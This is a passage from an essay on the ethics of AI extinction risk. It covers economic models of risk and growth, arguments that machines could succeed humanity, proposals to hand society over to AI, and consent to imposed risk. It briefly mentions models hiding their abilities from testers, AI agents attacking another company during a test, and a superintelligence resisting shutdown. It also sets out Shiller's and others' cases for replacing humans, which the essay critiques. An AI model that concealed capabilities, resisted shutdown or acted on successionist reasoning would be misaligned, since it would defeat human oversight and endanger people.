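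The formula recommends spending 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. With the full cost included, the formula would recommend spending 1% if the risk over the decade were about 2.6%. At the 1% risk Jones originally assumed, the interests of people now alive do not justify any spending, but counting one future generation would justify spending about 5% of GDP. His case therefore depends more on future people than he claims.

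### Whether growth makes people safer

Jones assumes that humanity is safe without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in a December 2025 version of their paper, that some dangerous technology may already exist. In that case, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. They argue that richer societies give up more for safety, for the same reason that Jones's planner grows more cautious as people get richer.

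In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this works only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely if γ is above 1, but if it is 1 or less, people keep accepting too much danger in return for wealth, and catastrophe eventually comes. Greater wealth affects safety policy much as a lower discount rate does, so growth could partly make up for people's indifference to later generations if governments respond to it well.

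They illustrate this with a yearly risk of 0.1% today, which rises for about 25 years and then falls as people spend more on safety. Humanity's chance of lasting indefinitely is then about 65%. A ten-year jump in technology would let people skip the danger of those years, raising that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump came from an AI with a just over 1% chance of killing everyone at its launch, the gain would disappear. Faster growth is therefore a weak reason to accept the much larger risks that many AI researchers report.

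### Objections to the planner's bargain

Extra growth cannot compensate the people AI kills. Economists often defend a policy that harms some people by showing that the winners gain enough to pay the losers, but nobody can pay the dead, and extinction leaves no winners. Jones's defenders could answer that everyone faces the same gamble beforehand, and that people accept danger for money. Economists estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers demand for riskier jobs, but the risks in those jobs are tiny. A worker who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would not necessarily accept a one in three chance for $3.3 million.

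People also differ in how much they stand to gain. If γ is 2, a woman who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption. She would want to run the AI at a yearly risk of 2%, which the average American would refuse. No decision can suit the two of them, because running the AI would put both their lives at risk. Richer people could also double her consumption by giving her money, without endangering anyone.

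Jones concedes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would disagree. The two are equal in his model because a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller forever. Real survivors could have more children and rebuild, as in Parfit's example of a war that kills 99% of humanity.

No one holds the planner's position, either. A commenter in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites Carl Shulman's objection that an early version of Aschenbrenner's argument treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Jones's model does too. A company that sells AI keeps the profits but bears only a tiny part of the loss if everyone dies, so it has reason to run the AI for longer than the planner would. Jones accepts that AI companies' decisions have huge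 effects on other people, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

The planner can also stop the AI whenever she likes. When γ is 2, she does so after four and a half years. If a superintelligence prevented people from switching it off, the danger would continue for as long as it ran.

Finally, the planner knows the risk exactly, whereas Jones calls his figures of 1% and 2% a year "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, she would use AI for 40 years if the risk were 1% and never start if it were 2%. If she thought the two figures equally likely, she would use it for about seven and a half years and accept a total risk of about 11%. She would learn little by trying it for a while, because humanity would probably survive at either level of risk. Five years without a catastrophe would move the odds only from even to about 51 to 49 in favor of 1%.

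## Whether machines could be humanity's descendants

If extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent good lives, it might matter less if others lived good lives in our place. Some writers think machines could, and regard AI systems as humanity's rightful heirs, or artificial successors, whether or not biological humans survive. Torres tells a story in which a machine kills everyone, but rules out this possibility by assuming that the machine has no moral standing. Without that assumption, someone could call the killing monstrous and still think the world afterwards contained someone who mattered morally.

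### The advocates of artificial heirs

The best-known version of this idea comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which describes robots as the children of our minds. Moravec expected robots to overtake people within decades. They would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while humanity faded away like an elderly parent. The comparison makes humanity's end sound natural, but humanity, unlike an elderly parent, may otherwise have a billion years left.

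The economist Robin Hanson argued in several essays in 2023 that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Our biological descendants will also have more power than we do and values we would find strange. Hanson is right that nobody can make their great-great-grandchildren agree with them. But those great-great-grandchildren won't kill anyone now alive to take over, and each generation gets to raise the next.

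Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, thinks that AIs, or humans whom AI has enhanced, will inevitably succeed humanity. He argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation can impose a single plan on the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton concludes that people should embrace this succession with courage and pride.

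That conclusion does not follow from the four steps. Everyone's death is also inevitable, but few people think that is a reason to welcome it early. Patel accepted every step but objected that kinship with our successors would be little comfort, since the Nazis were human too, and nobody who expected the next generation to be Nazis would calmly hand power to it. He wanted developers to treat AI as good parents treat a child, teaching it integrity without planning its career. Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values but accepted that any change should be voluntary.

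Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly made a blunter case to Elon Musk. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the New York Times report of the conversation. In that report, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. When Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital beings. Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* places the exchange at one of Musk's birthday parties and calls it alleged. If Page did say this, he used "best" to mean both most able to get resources and most valuable. Bacteria are very good at getting resources, but that doesn't make them more valuable than humans.

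In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, one of a series of interviews about a "worthy successor", Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, looks for intelligences that would deserve to steer the future after us. The writer David Shapiro, who once held similar views, takes Faggella to mean that we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026). A superintelligence could turn out to be unworthy, so a believer in worthy successors has as much reason as anyone to fear a machine that its makers do not understand.

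### Three meanings of "descendants"

People who discuss humanity's descendants may mean biological children, humans with technological enhancements, or AIs that were never human. Enhancement could go as far as uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Sam Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post, quoted in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought humanity could either merge with the machines or be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

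Musk used the same image in October 2026, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War* that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk had reportedly attacked Page for holding that view, though he did not say in his one-sentence remark what would happen to the humans.

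Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism", the usual name for belief in artificial heirs, hides how many people want biological humans to disappear. Some people who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to take over, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves. They can sincerely oppose human extinction in one sense and hope for it in another. The main claims about risk apply differently to AI descendants than to posthuman ones.

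| Claim | Biological children | Enhanced or uploaded humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile superintelligence kills everyone | They die, or nobody has them | Enhanced people die, and uploads last only as long as the machine leaves their computers running | The machine survives, perhaps without any experiences |
| Machines take all the power but spare people | They live without a say in their future | Some may keep up, most likely the rich | They hold the power |
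| Delay costs lives | People can go on having children during a delay | People now alive may die before the technology arrives | Nobody who exists loses anything |
| Nobody in the future is conscious | Does not apply | A serious doubt about uploads | A serious doubt |

Uploading also raises the question of whether the upload would be the same person. If a scan leaves a woman's brain intact, she and the program will both claim to be her, and she is unlikely to agree to die because the program is running. It is hard to see why destroying her brain during the scan would turn the copy into her. If it would not, uploads are more like children than survivors, and uploading does not save anyone now alive.

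Bostrom's estimates in "Astronomical Waste" depend on who counts as a descendant. His lower figure could refer to biological humans, but his higher one includes simulated people. Anyone who uses the higher figure to show how much would be lost through extinction already counts digital descendants, and would need a reason to exclude a conscious AI. The AI Impacts survey question covers human extinction or disempowerment, so even a peaceful succession by happy machines would count as the disaster to which the median respondent gives a 10% chance.

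### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the most careful argument that humans should make way for machines in a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*. As Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, presents it, the argument comes to this:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant feature we choose, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out humanity's worst faults fairly easily, so these creatures could have much better lives than ours.
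3. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would produce more wellbeing if we spent them on artificial creatures.
4. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to people alive at the time.
6. So once such creatures are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and give them our resources.

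Shiller rules out force and suicide. In his proposal, humanity would shrink over generations as people had artificial children instead of natural ones. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do and leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse. He also invites readers who can't accept the conclusion to take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

Shiller defends Premise 1, that we could create conscious minds to order, less than his other premises. In a footnote he reasons that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, a machine could act just as we do, and that we already infer from animals' behaviour that they have experiences. But a chatbot that has learned from human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Shiller grants that it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious.

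Doubt about whether machines would be conscious matters a great deal when nobody could reverse the decision to replace humanity. Suppose a human life has a value of 80, and an artificial life has a value of 160 if it is conscious and 0 if it isn't. With a 40% chance of consciousness, the artificial life has an expected value of 64, so replacement is worse. With a 60% chance, the expected value is 96, and replacement looks better. Even then, it would be wiser to keep humanity going until there was a reliable test for consciousness.

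In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence may well not be conscious, even if conscious machines are possible. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played well without feeling pleasure or pain. If consciousness is unnecessary for efficient thinking, a machine that did not value it would have no reason to keep it or to build it into other machines. They guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is significantly below 50%, and the chance of it caring about happy experiences even lower.

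Yudkowsky and Soares say that these are guesses. Consciousness arose in animals without anyone wanting it, which is some evidence that it helps with thinking. But an advocate of succession needs more than a fair chance that somebody will be there to enjoy the future. A future can contain intelligence and endless complexity without being good for anyone. Soares illustrates this with a story in which a machine burns every living thing for fuel, then fills galaxies with puppet shows that are all different and that nobody watches.

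Premise 2, that we could leave our faults out, is weaker. Shiller points out that evolution shaped people for survival rather than wellbeing, which is why they age, want what they can't have and are cruel to outsiders. He thinks machines could be wise, caring and permanently healthy. But developers cannot yet choose a machine's character, as OpenAI learned when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Shiller's premise assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem and learned how to make a machine's life good for the machine. His argument therefore doesn't support building a superintelligence that might escape its makers' control.

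He deals better with the objection that imperfection gives life its depth. He replies that if struggle is good for us, designers can give machines some struggles too, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had the ideal amount of pain or lifespan. He is less convincing on whether people could improve themselves instead. He expects that designing a new creature will be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. He may be right, but Bostrom's case for superintelligence assumes that it could halt human ageing, and a machine that could do that might also remove other human faults.

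Premise 3, that humans use resources which machines could use better, is plausible if everyone must share the Earth. Humans need farmland, and Shiller adds in a footnote that clearing away all animal life would be about as plausible, since wild animals suffer so much. The premise is much weaker if machines can leave. Bostrom's supercluster has ten trillion stars, so leaving one to humanity would reduce the machines' energy by one ten-trillionth. Shiller's own principle requires that taking that star "greatly improve" someone's wellbeing, and it would not. A strict believer in the total view might still favor taking it, but Shiller does not rely on that view.

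He also concedes that small human communities could survive for the sake of diversity, as we keep gorillas and giant pandas. Humanity would then not be extinct. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick holds, such a small population might preserve most of what matters, though the people in it might dislike being kept this way.

Premise 4, the duty to benefit future generations, is stronger than it looks. Shiller derives it from the duty not to harm them. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to heat the planet for a small gain, despite the non-identity problem. So the duty not to harm must be a duty not to choose a worse-off population when a better-off one is possible, which would also require us to choose the better-off machines. Shiller adds that most policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if only the bad ones counted.

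This conclusion doesn't require the total view. It also follows from Parfit's principle for cases in which the same number of people live either way. If the choice is between ten billion machines at a welfare level of 160 and ten billion humans at 80, the principle implies that the world with humans is worse. Someone who uses the principle to condemn the depletion of resources has to explain why it should apply only to humans. Narveson's followers can avoid the conclusion, since on their view nobody loses if the happy machines never exist. But they would also have no complaint on behalf of unborn humans if everyone freely chose artificial children.

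One way to avoid the conclusion is to accept the premise but limit its strength. Shiller compares the premise to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents choosing between possible children should have the one who can expect the best life. But those parents have a child of their own whichever they choose. A couple who give up having children so that a happier machine can exist are making a sacrifice, and we do not normally expect people to sacrifice that much for strangers.

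Premise 5, that dying out would be a small loss to the living, has the same problem. Shiller answers that the last humans would have the company of each other and of their artificial offspring. But for many people, raising a child is the most important thing they do, and Shiller says that a right to reproductive freedom may entitle them to keep doing it. If billions of people lost the chance to raise children, the total loss does not look small.

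Scheffler thought that people's projects would lose much of their point if nobody came after them. Artificial heirs might also reduce that loss. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. A composer's work would keep more of its point if the machines loved music, but a cancer researcher's would not, because machines don't get cancer. Danaher's argument supports creating artificial offspring just as well if humans continue to live alongside them.

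### Beings who would matter more than we do

Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, followed Parfit's reasoning about lost future lives to a more extreme conclusion than Shiller's. A superintelligence might have experiences as far above ours as ours are above a guinea pig's. If failing to bring about valuable lives is a terrible loss, so is failing to build such a mind, which Torres compared to a pre-emptive strike against the machine. Anyone who thinks we must prevent extinction for the sake of future happiness would then have to think we must build superintelligence for the same reason.

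The total view supports an obligation of this kind, but not an obligation to hurry. The machine's happiness would last a very long time, so by Bostrom's reasoning almost any delay that made a good outcome more likely would be worthwhile.

Torres then supposed that a single superintelligence could be happier than all humans together, and that the right action is whatever produces the most happiness. On those assumptions, we ought to let the machine torture and kill people if it enjoyed doing so, or take us apart for material if it enjoyed making paperclips, much as builders don't ask the worms and squirrels before starting on a house. Torres presented this conditionally, as a problem for humanity. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a similar objection to utilitarianism in 1974 with his "utility monster", which gains more from everything than anyone else loses.

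A defender of the total view can say that we should build a machine with harmless pleasures. That is a good answer while people still control what the machine will enjoy. But if they fail and it loves torture, the total view implies that it should be allowed to torture. Most people would conclude that adding up happiness can't be all there is to ethics, which gives them less reason to accept the duty to build the machine.

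Creating such beings could also be wrong. Carl Shulman and Bostrom named them superbeneficiaries in 2020. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries*, describes three ways AIs could qualify. They might feel pleasure without our biological limits, live through more experience in each hour, or multiply by copying. These advantages combine. A mind with ten times our capacity for pleasure, running a thousand times faster, in a million copies, would enjoy as much in a year as ten billion people, more than are alive today. We might then have to put its interests before ours and make more copies of it.

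Conklin argues that we have a stronger obligation not to create superbeneficiaries. She borrows from the argument that people should have fewer children because climate change threatens humanity's survival. AIs need rare metals and a lot of energy, and the mining and waste poison land and water. If we had a duty to keep making more of them, fulfilling it would exhaust the materials they depend on and endanger us too. A smaller human population could live on renewable resources, but she thinks even a stable population of machines would eventually run out of materials.

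This argument depends heavily on present-day manufacturing. It wouldn't apply to machines that could recycle their parts or mine asteroids, and even on Earth it seems to support limiting the number of superbeneficiaries more than creating none. A simpler argument for creating none is that we have a strong reason not to create a being whose existence would oblige us to give up our land or our lives, and if we don't create it, nobody exists who can complain. Narveson's view supports this reasoning, but the total view conflicts with it because the reasoning lets people avoid a duty by ensuring that nobody exists to claim it.

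### Loyalty to our own kind

Page's insult and Shiller's article both present a preference for humans as a prejudice. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own race or sex. The comparison is fair when someone ignores a machine's suffering merely because it is made of silicon. It doesn't fit someone who would rather have human grandchildren than build a machine, because that preference wrongs nobody, whereas a racist wrongs people who exist. Parents may also save their own child from a fire before a stranger's cleverer child without being accused of bigotry.

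*Why I am not a successionist*, a 2025 post on an online forum, defends this kind of partiality. It contrasts chimpanzees evolving into humans with chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, and the llamas then becoming wise and good, peacefully sterilising the chimpanzees and taking over the planet. The post argues for a future in which our actual descendants spread more slowly and with less total happiness. It accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly certain anyway.

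The example makes replacement look worse partly because the llamas sterilise the chimpanzees against their will. If the chimpanzees had adopted the llamas and chosen them as heirs, the case would be less clear. Partiality permits people to prefer their own descendants, and therefore to refuse Shiller's proposal. It does not show that people who accept the proposal for themselves are mistaken, and it gives nobody a right to mistreat conscious machines that already exist.

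A successor's merits also do not excuse killing its predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a talk in which Sutton asked his audience to imagine that AIs "kill us all" and then asked, "is it so bad?" He pointed out that humans had succeeded earlier species too. But even a gifted heir may not murder his parents to inherit their house. A valuable successor might make the world better afterwards, but killing people who wanted to stay alive would still wrong them.

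Yudkowsky and Soares think there is little real conflict between humans and worthy machines. They would like humanity to build minds greater than its own one day, including strange ones. But they argue that most possible minds would not care about anyone else's flourishing, and that one that seized all the resources would prevent other civilisations, artificial or human, from ever arising. People who care about digital beings therefore have the same reason to stop the first careless attempt as people who care only about humans. The two groups would start to disagree only if developers learned how to make a machine that was both happy and generous.

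### Handing over society

Machines could replace humans in power without killing anyone. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes how this could happen in *The Silent Consensus*, a 2026 lecture published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. A company finds that its AI systems do research, negotiate and invest better when people don't intervene. Its competitors have to follow or lose business, and governments hand their work over to AI for similar reasons. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but in the end humans live very comfortably without controlling where society goes. Ball thinks that many people in technology quietly expect this, some because they like the idea and others because they can't imagine an alternative.

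Ball rejects it and bases humanity's claim to run the world on its past. He argues that humans discovered morality and law and built civilisation, so civilisation belongs to them, however clever machines become. He concedes that machines which have read nearly all of humanity's written record are in some sense heirs as well. That weakens his argument, because people now alive didn't discover morality either. They inherited it, largely by learning, and machines could have inherited it the same way. He is more persuasive when he observes that citizens do not lose their rights because a neighbour has better judgement. But this supports an equal say for humans rather than human supremacy, and conscious machines could demand an equal say too.

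Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar protest in a November 2026 post. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that technology should give all humans more power over their lives. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a follow-up in which he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He also said there that Mark Zuckerberg wanted AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of making AI improve itself.

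Wang also wrote that he could hardly imagine humans controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, the only sure way to avoid handing over control is not to build such a system, yet he runs a Meta division with superintelligence in its name. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

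Others would welcome a handover under the right conditions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a pseudonymous essay by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that it is very important for AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, once developers have aligned and thoroughly tested them. The author wants AIs whose values change as they reflect, so that today's moral mistakes do not last forever. Past views on slavery show why this is attractive. But a test shows at most what a machine values now, and these machines could later reach conclusions that their testers would have found appalling. Humans could correct a bad result if they could still take the power back, but a permanent handover would leave them depending on the machines to notice their own mistakes.

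Some people expect humans to hand control to machines permanently, but don't want this to happen. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a machine, with luck a kind one, to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. He is right, but he could present those as the alternatives only because he had already decided that nobody could stop superintelligence.

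## Imposing the risk without consent

Most people have no say in whether companies build superintelligence, although everyone would share the danger. Häggström compares this to a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has started to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. You would refuse to accept a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car in order to save five minutes.

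Häggström's driver stands for Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote. A new AI model could do much more good than saving five minutes. But Altman would be risking the lives of eight billion people instead of four people, nobody can reliably estimate the danger, and unlike the driver, he doesn't ask the people he puts at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

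GPT-5 came out that month without causing such a disaster, but releasing it may still have been reckless, just as a driver may be reckless to jump a canal even if the car lands safely. The example is persuasive partly because the benefit is tiny. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital lay across the canal, she might gladly accept a 1% risk, but the other passengers could still object to her accepting it for them.

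Häggström finds one precedent for risking everything on the planet. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, so nobody can have read the final version before the test, but the physicists evidently still thought the question needed more work after the bomb had gone off. In 2023 OpenAI likewise judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, called for further research, and released the model.

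The physicists could at least calculate from known physics whether the air would burn, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable system will do.

### The Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%. After some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger, he estimated about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

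Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, also thought that nuclear war, climate change and other dangers already made a catastrophe this century much more than 2% likely. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, its other benefits could justify going ahead, as he recommends, "with extreme caution". But a 2% risk of extinction still means 166 million expected deaths among people now alive. Aaronson was also weighing the risk against a very large benefit, much larger than the next version of a chatbot offers.

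Häggström warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model separately. If every release has an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity survives *n* releases with probability 0.98ⁿ. That probability is 82% after 10 releases and first drops below 50% after 35, to 49.3%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could have a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The risks from different releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current training methods always produce a lethal machine at a certain level of ability. Once one model at that level has proved harmless, further models like it add no risk, and the total stays at 2%. The risk also varies between models, and was presumably much lower for GPT-4 than it would be for a superintelligence. The combined risk of 35 releases may therefore be lower than if each added an independent 2%,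 but a company that calls its own 2% acceptable still has to count the risks that its earlier models and its competitors add.

Faust staked only his own soul, but pursuing superintelligence puts other people at risk too. Aaronson can decide what risk he would take for himself, but his neighbour may accept no more than one in a million, and the same catastrophe would kill them both. If each developer may go ahead whenever the risk is below its own limit, the most reckless developer determines how much risk everyone faces.

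### Why medical consent does not scale

A doctor who proposes an operation must explain the dangers and let the patient refuse. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman would wrong him by risking his life without this kind of informed consent. But if everyone has a veto, any one of 8.3 billion people can stop the project. The same rule would have stopped nearly every railway and power station. According to Häggström, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

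In other work, Hansson has proposed a different test: exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic comes close to passing. My neighbour's driving endangers me, but I may drive too, and an ambulance can reach me by the same road. Superintelligence would pass only if the people it endangered had a fair share of the benefits and gained more than they risked. A farmer who could never afford the new medicines would bear the full danger and gain very little.

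Häggström thinks the closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2016, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examined what consent to geoengineering could mean. No country can cool only its own air, and if the spraying weakened the monsoon, the farmers who depend on its rain could not opt out.

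People can consent explicitly, by their actions, or hypothetically, meaning that they would agree if asked properly. Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to superintelligence. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the American polling firm Bryson Gillette, 46% of adults said they used AI tools at least once a week. But asking a chatbot to draft an email doesn't imply consent to superintelligence, just as buying petrol doesn't imply consent to geoengineering. Hypothetical consent is more promising because it depends on what risk everyone would have reason to accept, but developers can easily assume that the public would agree with them.

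### Votes and payments

Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democratic elections. This would require campaigns to centre on AI risk and voters to understand it, and he wrote in 2025 that neither was the case. By the American midterm campaign of 2026, the data centres that power AI had become prominent in major races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A vote on building data centres would still not settle whether voters accept a risk of extinction.

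Majorities often impose risks on minorities, for instance when a parliament approves a nuclear power station. People in the minority can usually move away or campaign to reverse the decision at the next election, but neither is possible with a superintelligence that kills everyone. Even if American voters were perfectly informed, an American election would leave out about 96% of humanity, so collective consent would require many governments to agree.

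Paying people to accept the risk would acknowledge the burden it places on them. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so by that measure a fair price for a 2% risk of death is $200,000 per person. Paying that to everyone alive would cost about $1.7 quadrillion, over ten times the world's annual output. People in poorer countries might accept less, but largely because they need the money more. A payment also amounts to consent only if people may refuse it, which would again give each person a veto.

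### Speaking for people not yet born

About two billion people alive today are under 15, too young to give valid consent to such a risk. Parents decide for them, within limits. A mother may agree to a dangerous operation if it is her son's best chance, but she may not enter a healthy child in a potentially lethal experiment to help other people. By the same standard, someone acting for children could accept superintelligence only if it improved the children's own prospects.

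Representing the unborn is harder, because they can't choose their representative or tell her that she is wrong. Some governments still try, including Wales, which has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. Even without knowing who will be alive in 2100, the commissioner knows that they will want clean water.

The decision about superintelligence also affects whether future people will exist at all. On Narveson's person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so a commissioner who opposed extinction on their behalf would represent nobody. If humanity survived under the control of machines, she could demand a say for the people living then, but she could not claim that the builders had made them worse off, because different people would have existed otherwise (the non-identity problem).

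On the total view, a representative of future people would speak for so many possible people that their interests would nearly always outweigh those of the living. It would be more reasonable to let her demand evidence and argue for a delay than to give her a vote for each possible person. But her agreement could not count as the consent of the unborn, since they never authorised her.

### The burden of proof

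Häggström does not give a value for his own Faust parameter, except to say it is far below the present danger. He wants developers to show convincingly that the risk from a model is small before they release it. Drug companies have a similar duty to show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it.

He argues that the companies' safety tests cannot meet this standard. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and people kept discovering new abilities in models like GPT-4 for months after release. A model clever enough to recognise a test could also hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it is not deceiving them. Testers also have to run the model, which can itself be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test.

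A burden of proof determines who has to wait when the evidence is inconclusive, but not how small the risk must be. If regulators demand near certainty and no test can provide it, the rule amounts to a ban. Proof also doesn't replace consent, because a company that proved its risk was exactly 1% would still be imposing that risk on people who might refuse it.

Häggström's demand resembles the precautionary principle, a common form of which is that scientific uncertainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, uses the principle to argue for a duty of caution about building general intelligence of any kind. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans can already destroy themselves after about 300,000 years. Klotz infers that the danger may lie in general intelligence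 itself, in which case even a well-aligned machine would be dangerous.

This comparison is biased in favor of the crabs because it compares a few unusually durable lineages with a single species and leaves out the vast number of unintelligent species that died out. One intelligent species is also too few to show what intelligence usually leads to. The case for precaution is stronger when it rests on the particular ways a superintelligence could escape control.

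Like Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's existence, the principle can forbid every option. A more defensible version gives special weight to keeping the ability to correct mistakes, which extinction would end and a country's five-year pause on AI would not.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build the technology safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. These are minimum conditions, so someone could sign the statement and still oppose superintelligence after both had been met.

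The signatories disagree about much else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* gave an early count of over 50,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's page for the Statement has since shown 71,390, and its list of open letters shows 134,015. Even the highest count is about one person in 60,000 worldwide, so the signatures show that the concern is broad, but not that humanity as a whole shares it.

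The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the Statement was too vague to turn into policy. Its inconsistent definitions of superintelligence support him. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as significantly better than all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release requires only that it outperform them at "most". A regulator using the second definition would have to ban some systems that the first would allow. The Statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or which public has to agree.

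Scientists may also be unable to agree that a superintelligence would be safe without studying one, which the prohibition would prevent. Supporters of the prohibition can reply that physicists used calculations, not a trial explosion, to show that the atmosphere would not burn. If no comparable theory of AI is possible, the prohibition would last indefinitely. Russell says in the press release that the prohibition is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if developers can eventually meet the demand.

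In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti reports that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, argues that merely slowing development would leave the danger in place. Also in September, several world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race. In *Statement*, the institute's director, Aguirre (2026), welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

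Companies kept developing more capable systems. In November, after Meta's Alexandr Wang had announced that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to ban it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Whether governments could enforce a ban through a treaty is a separate problem.

### What polls can show about consent

The institute published a poll alongside the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

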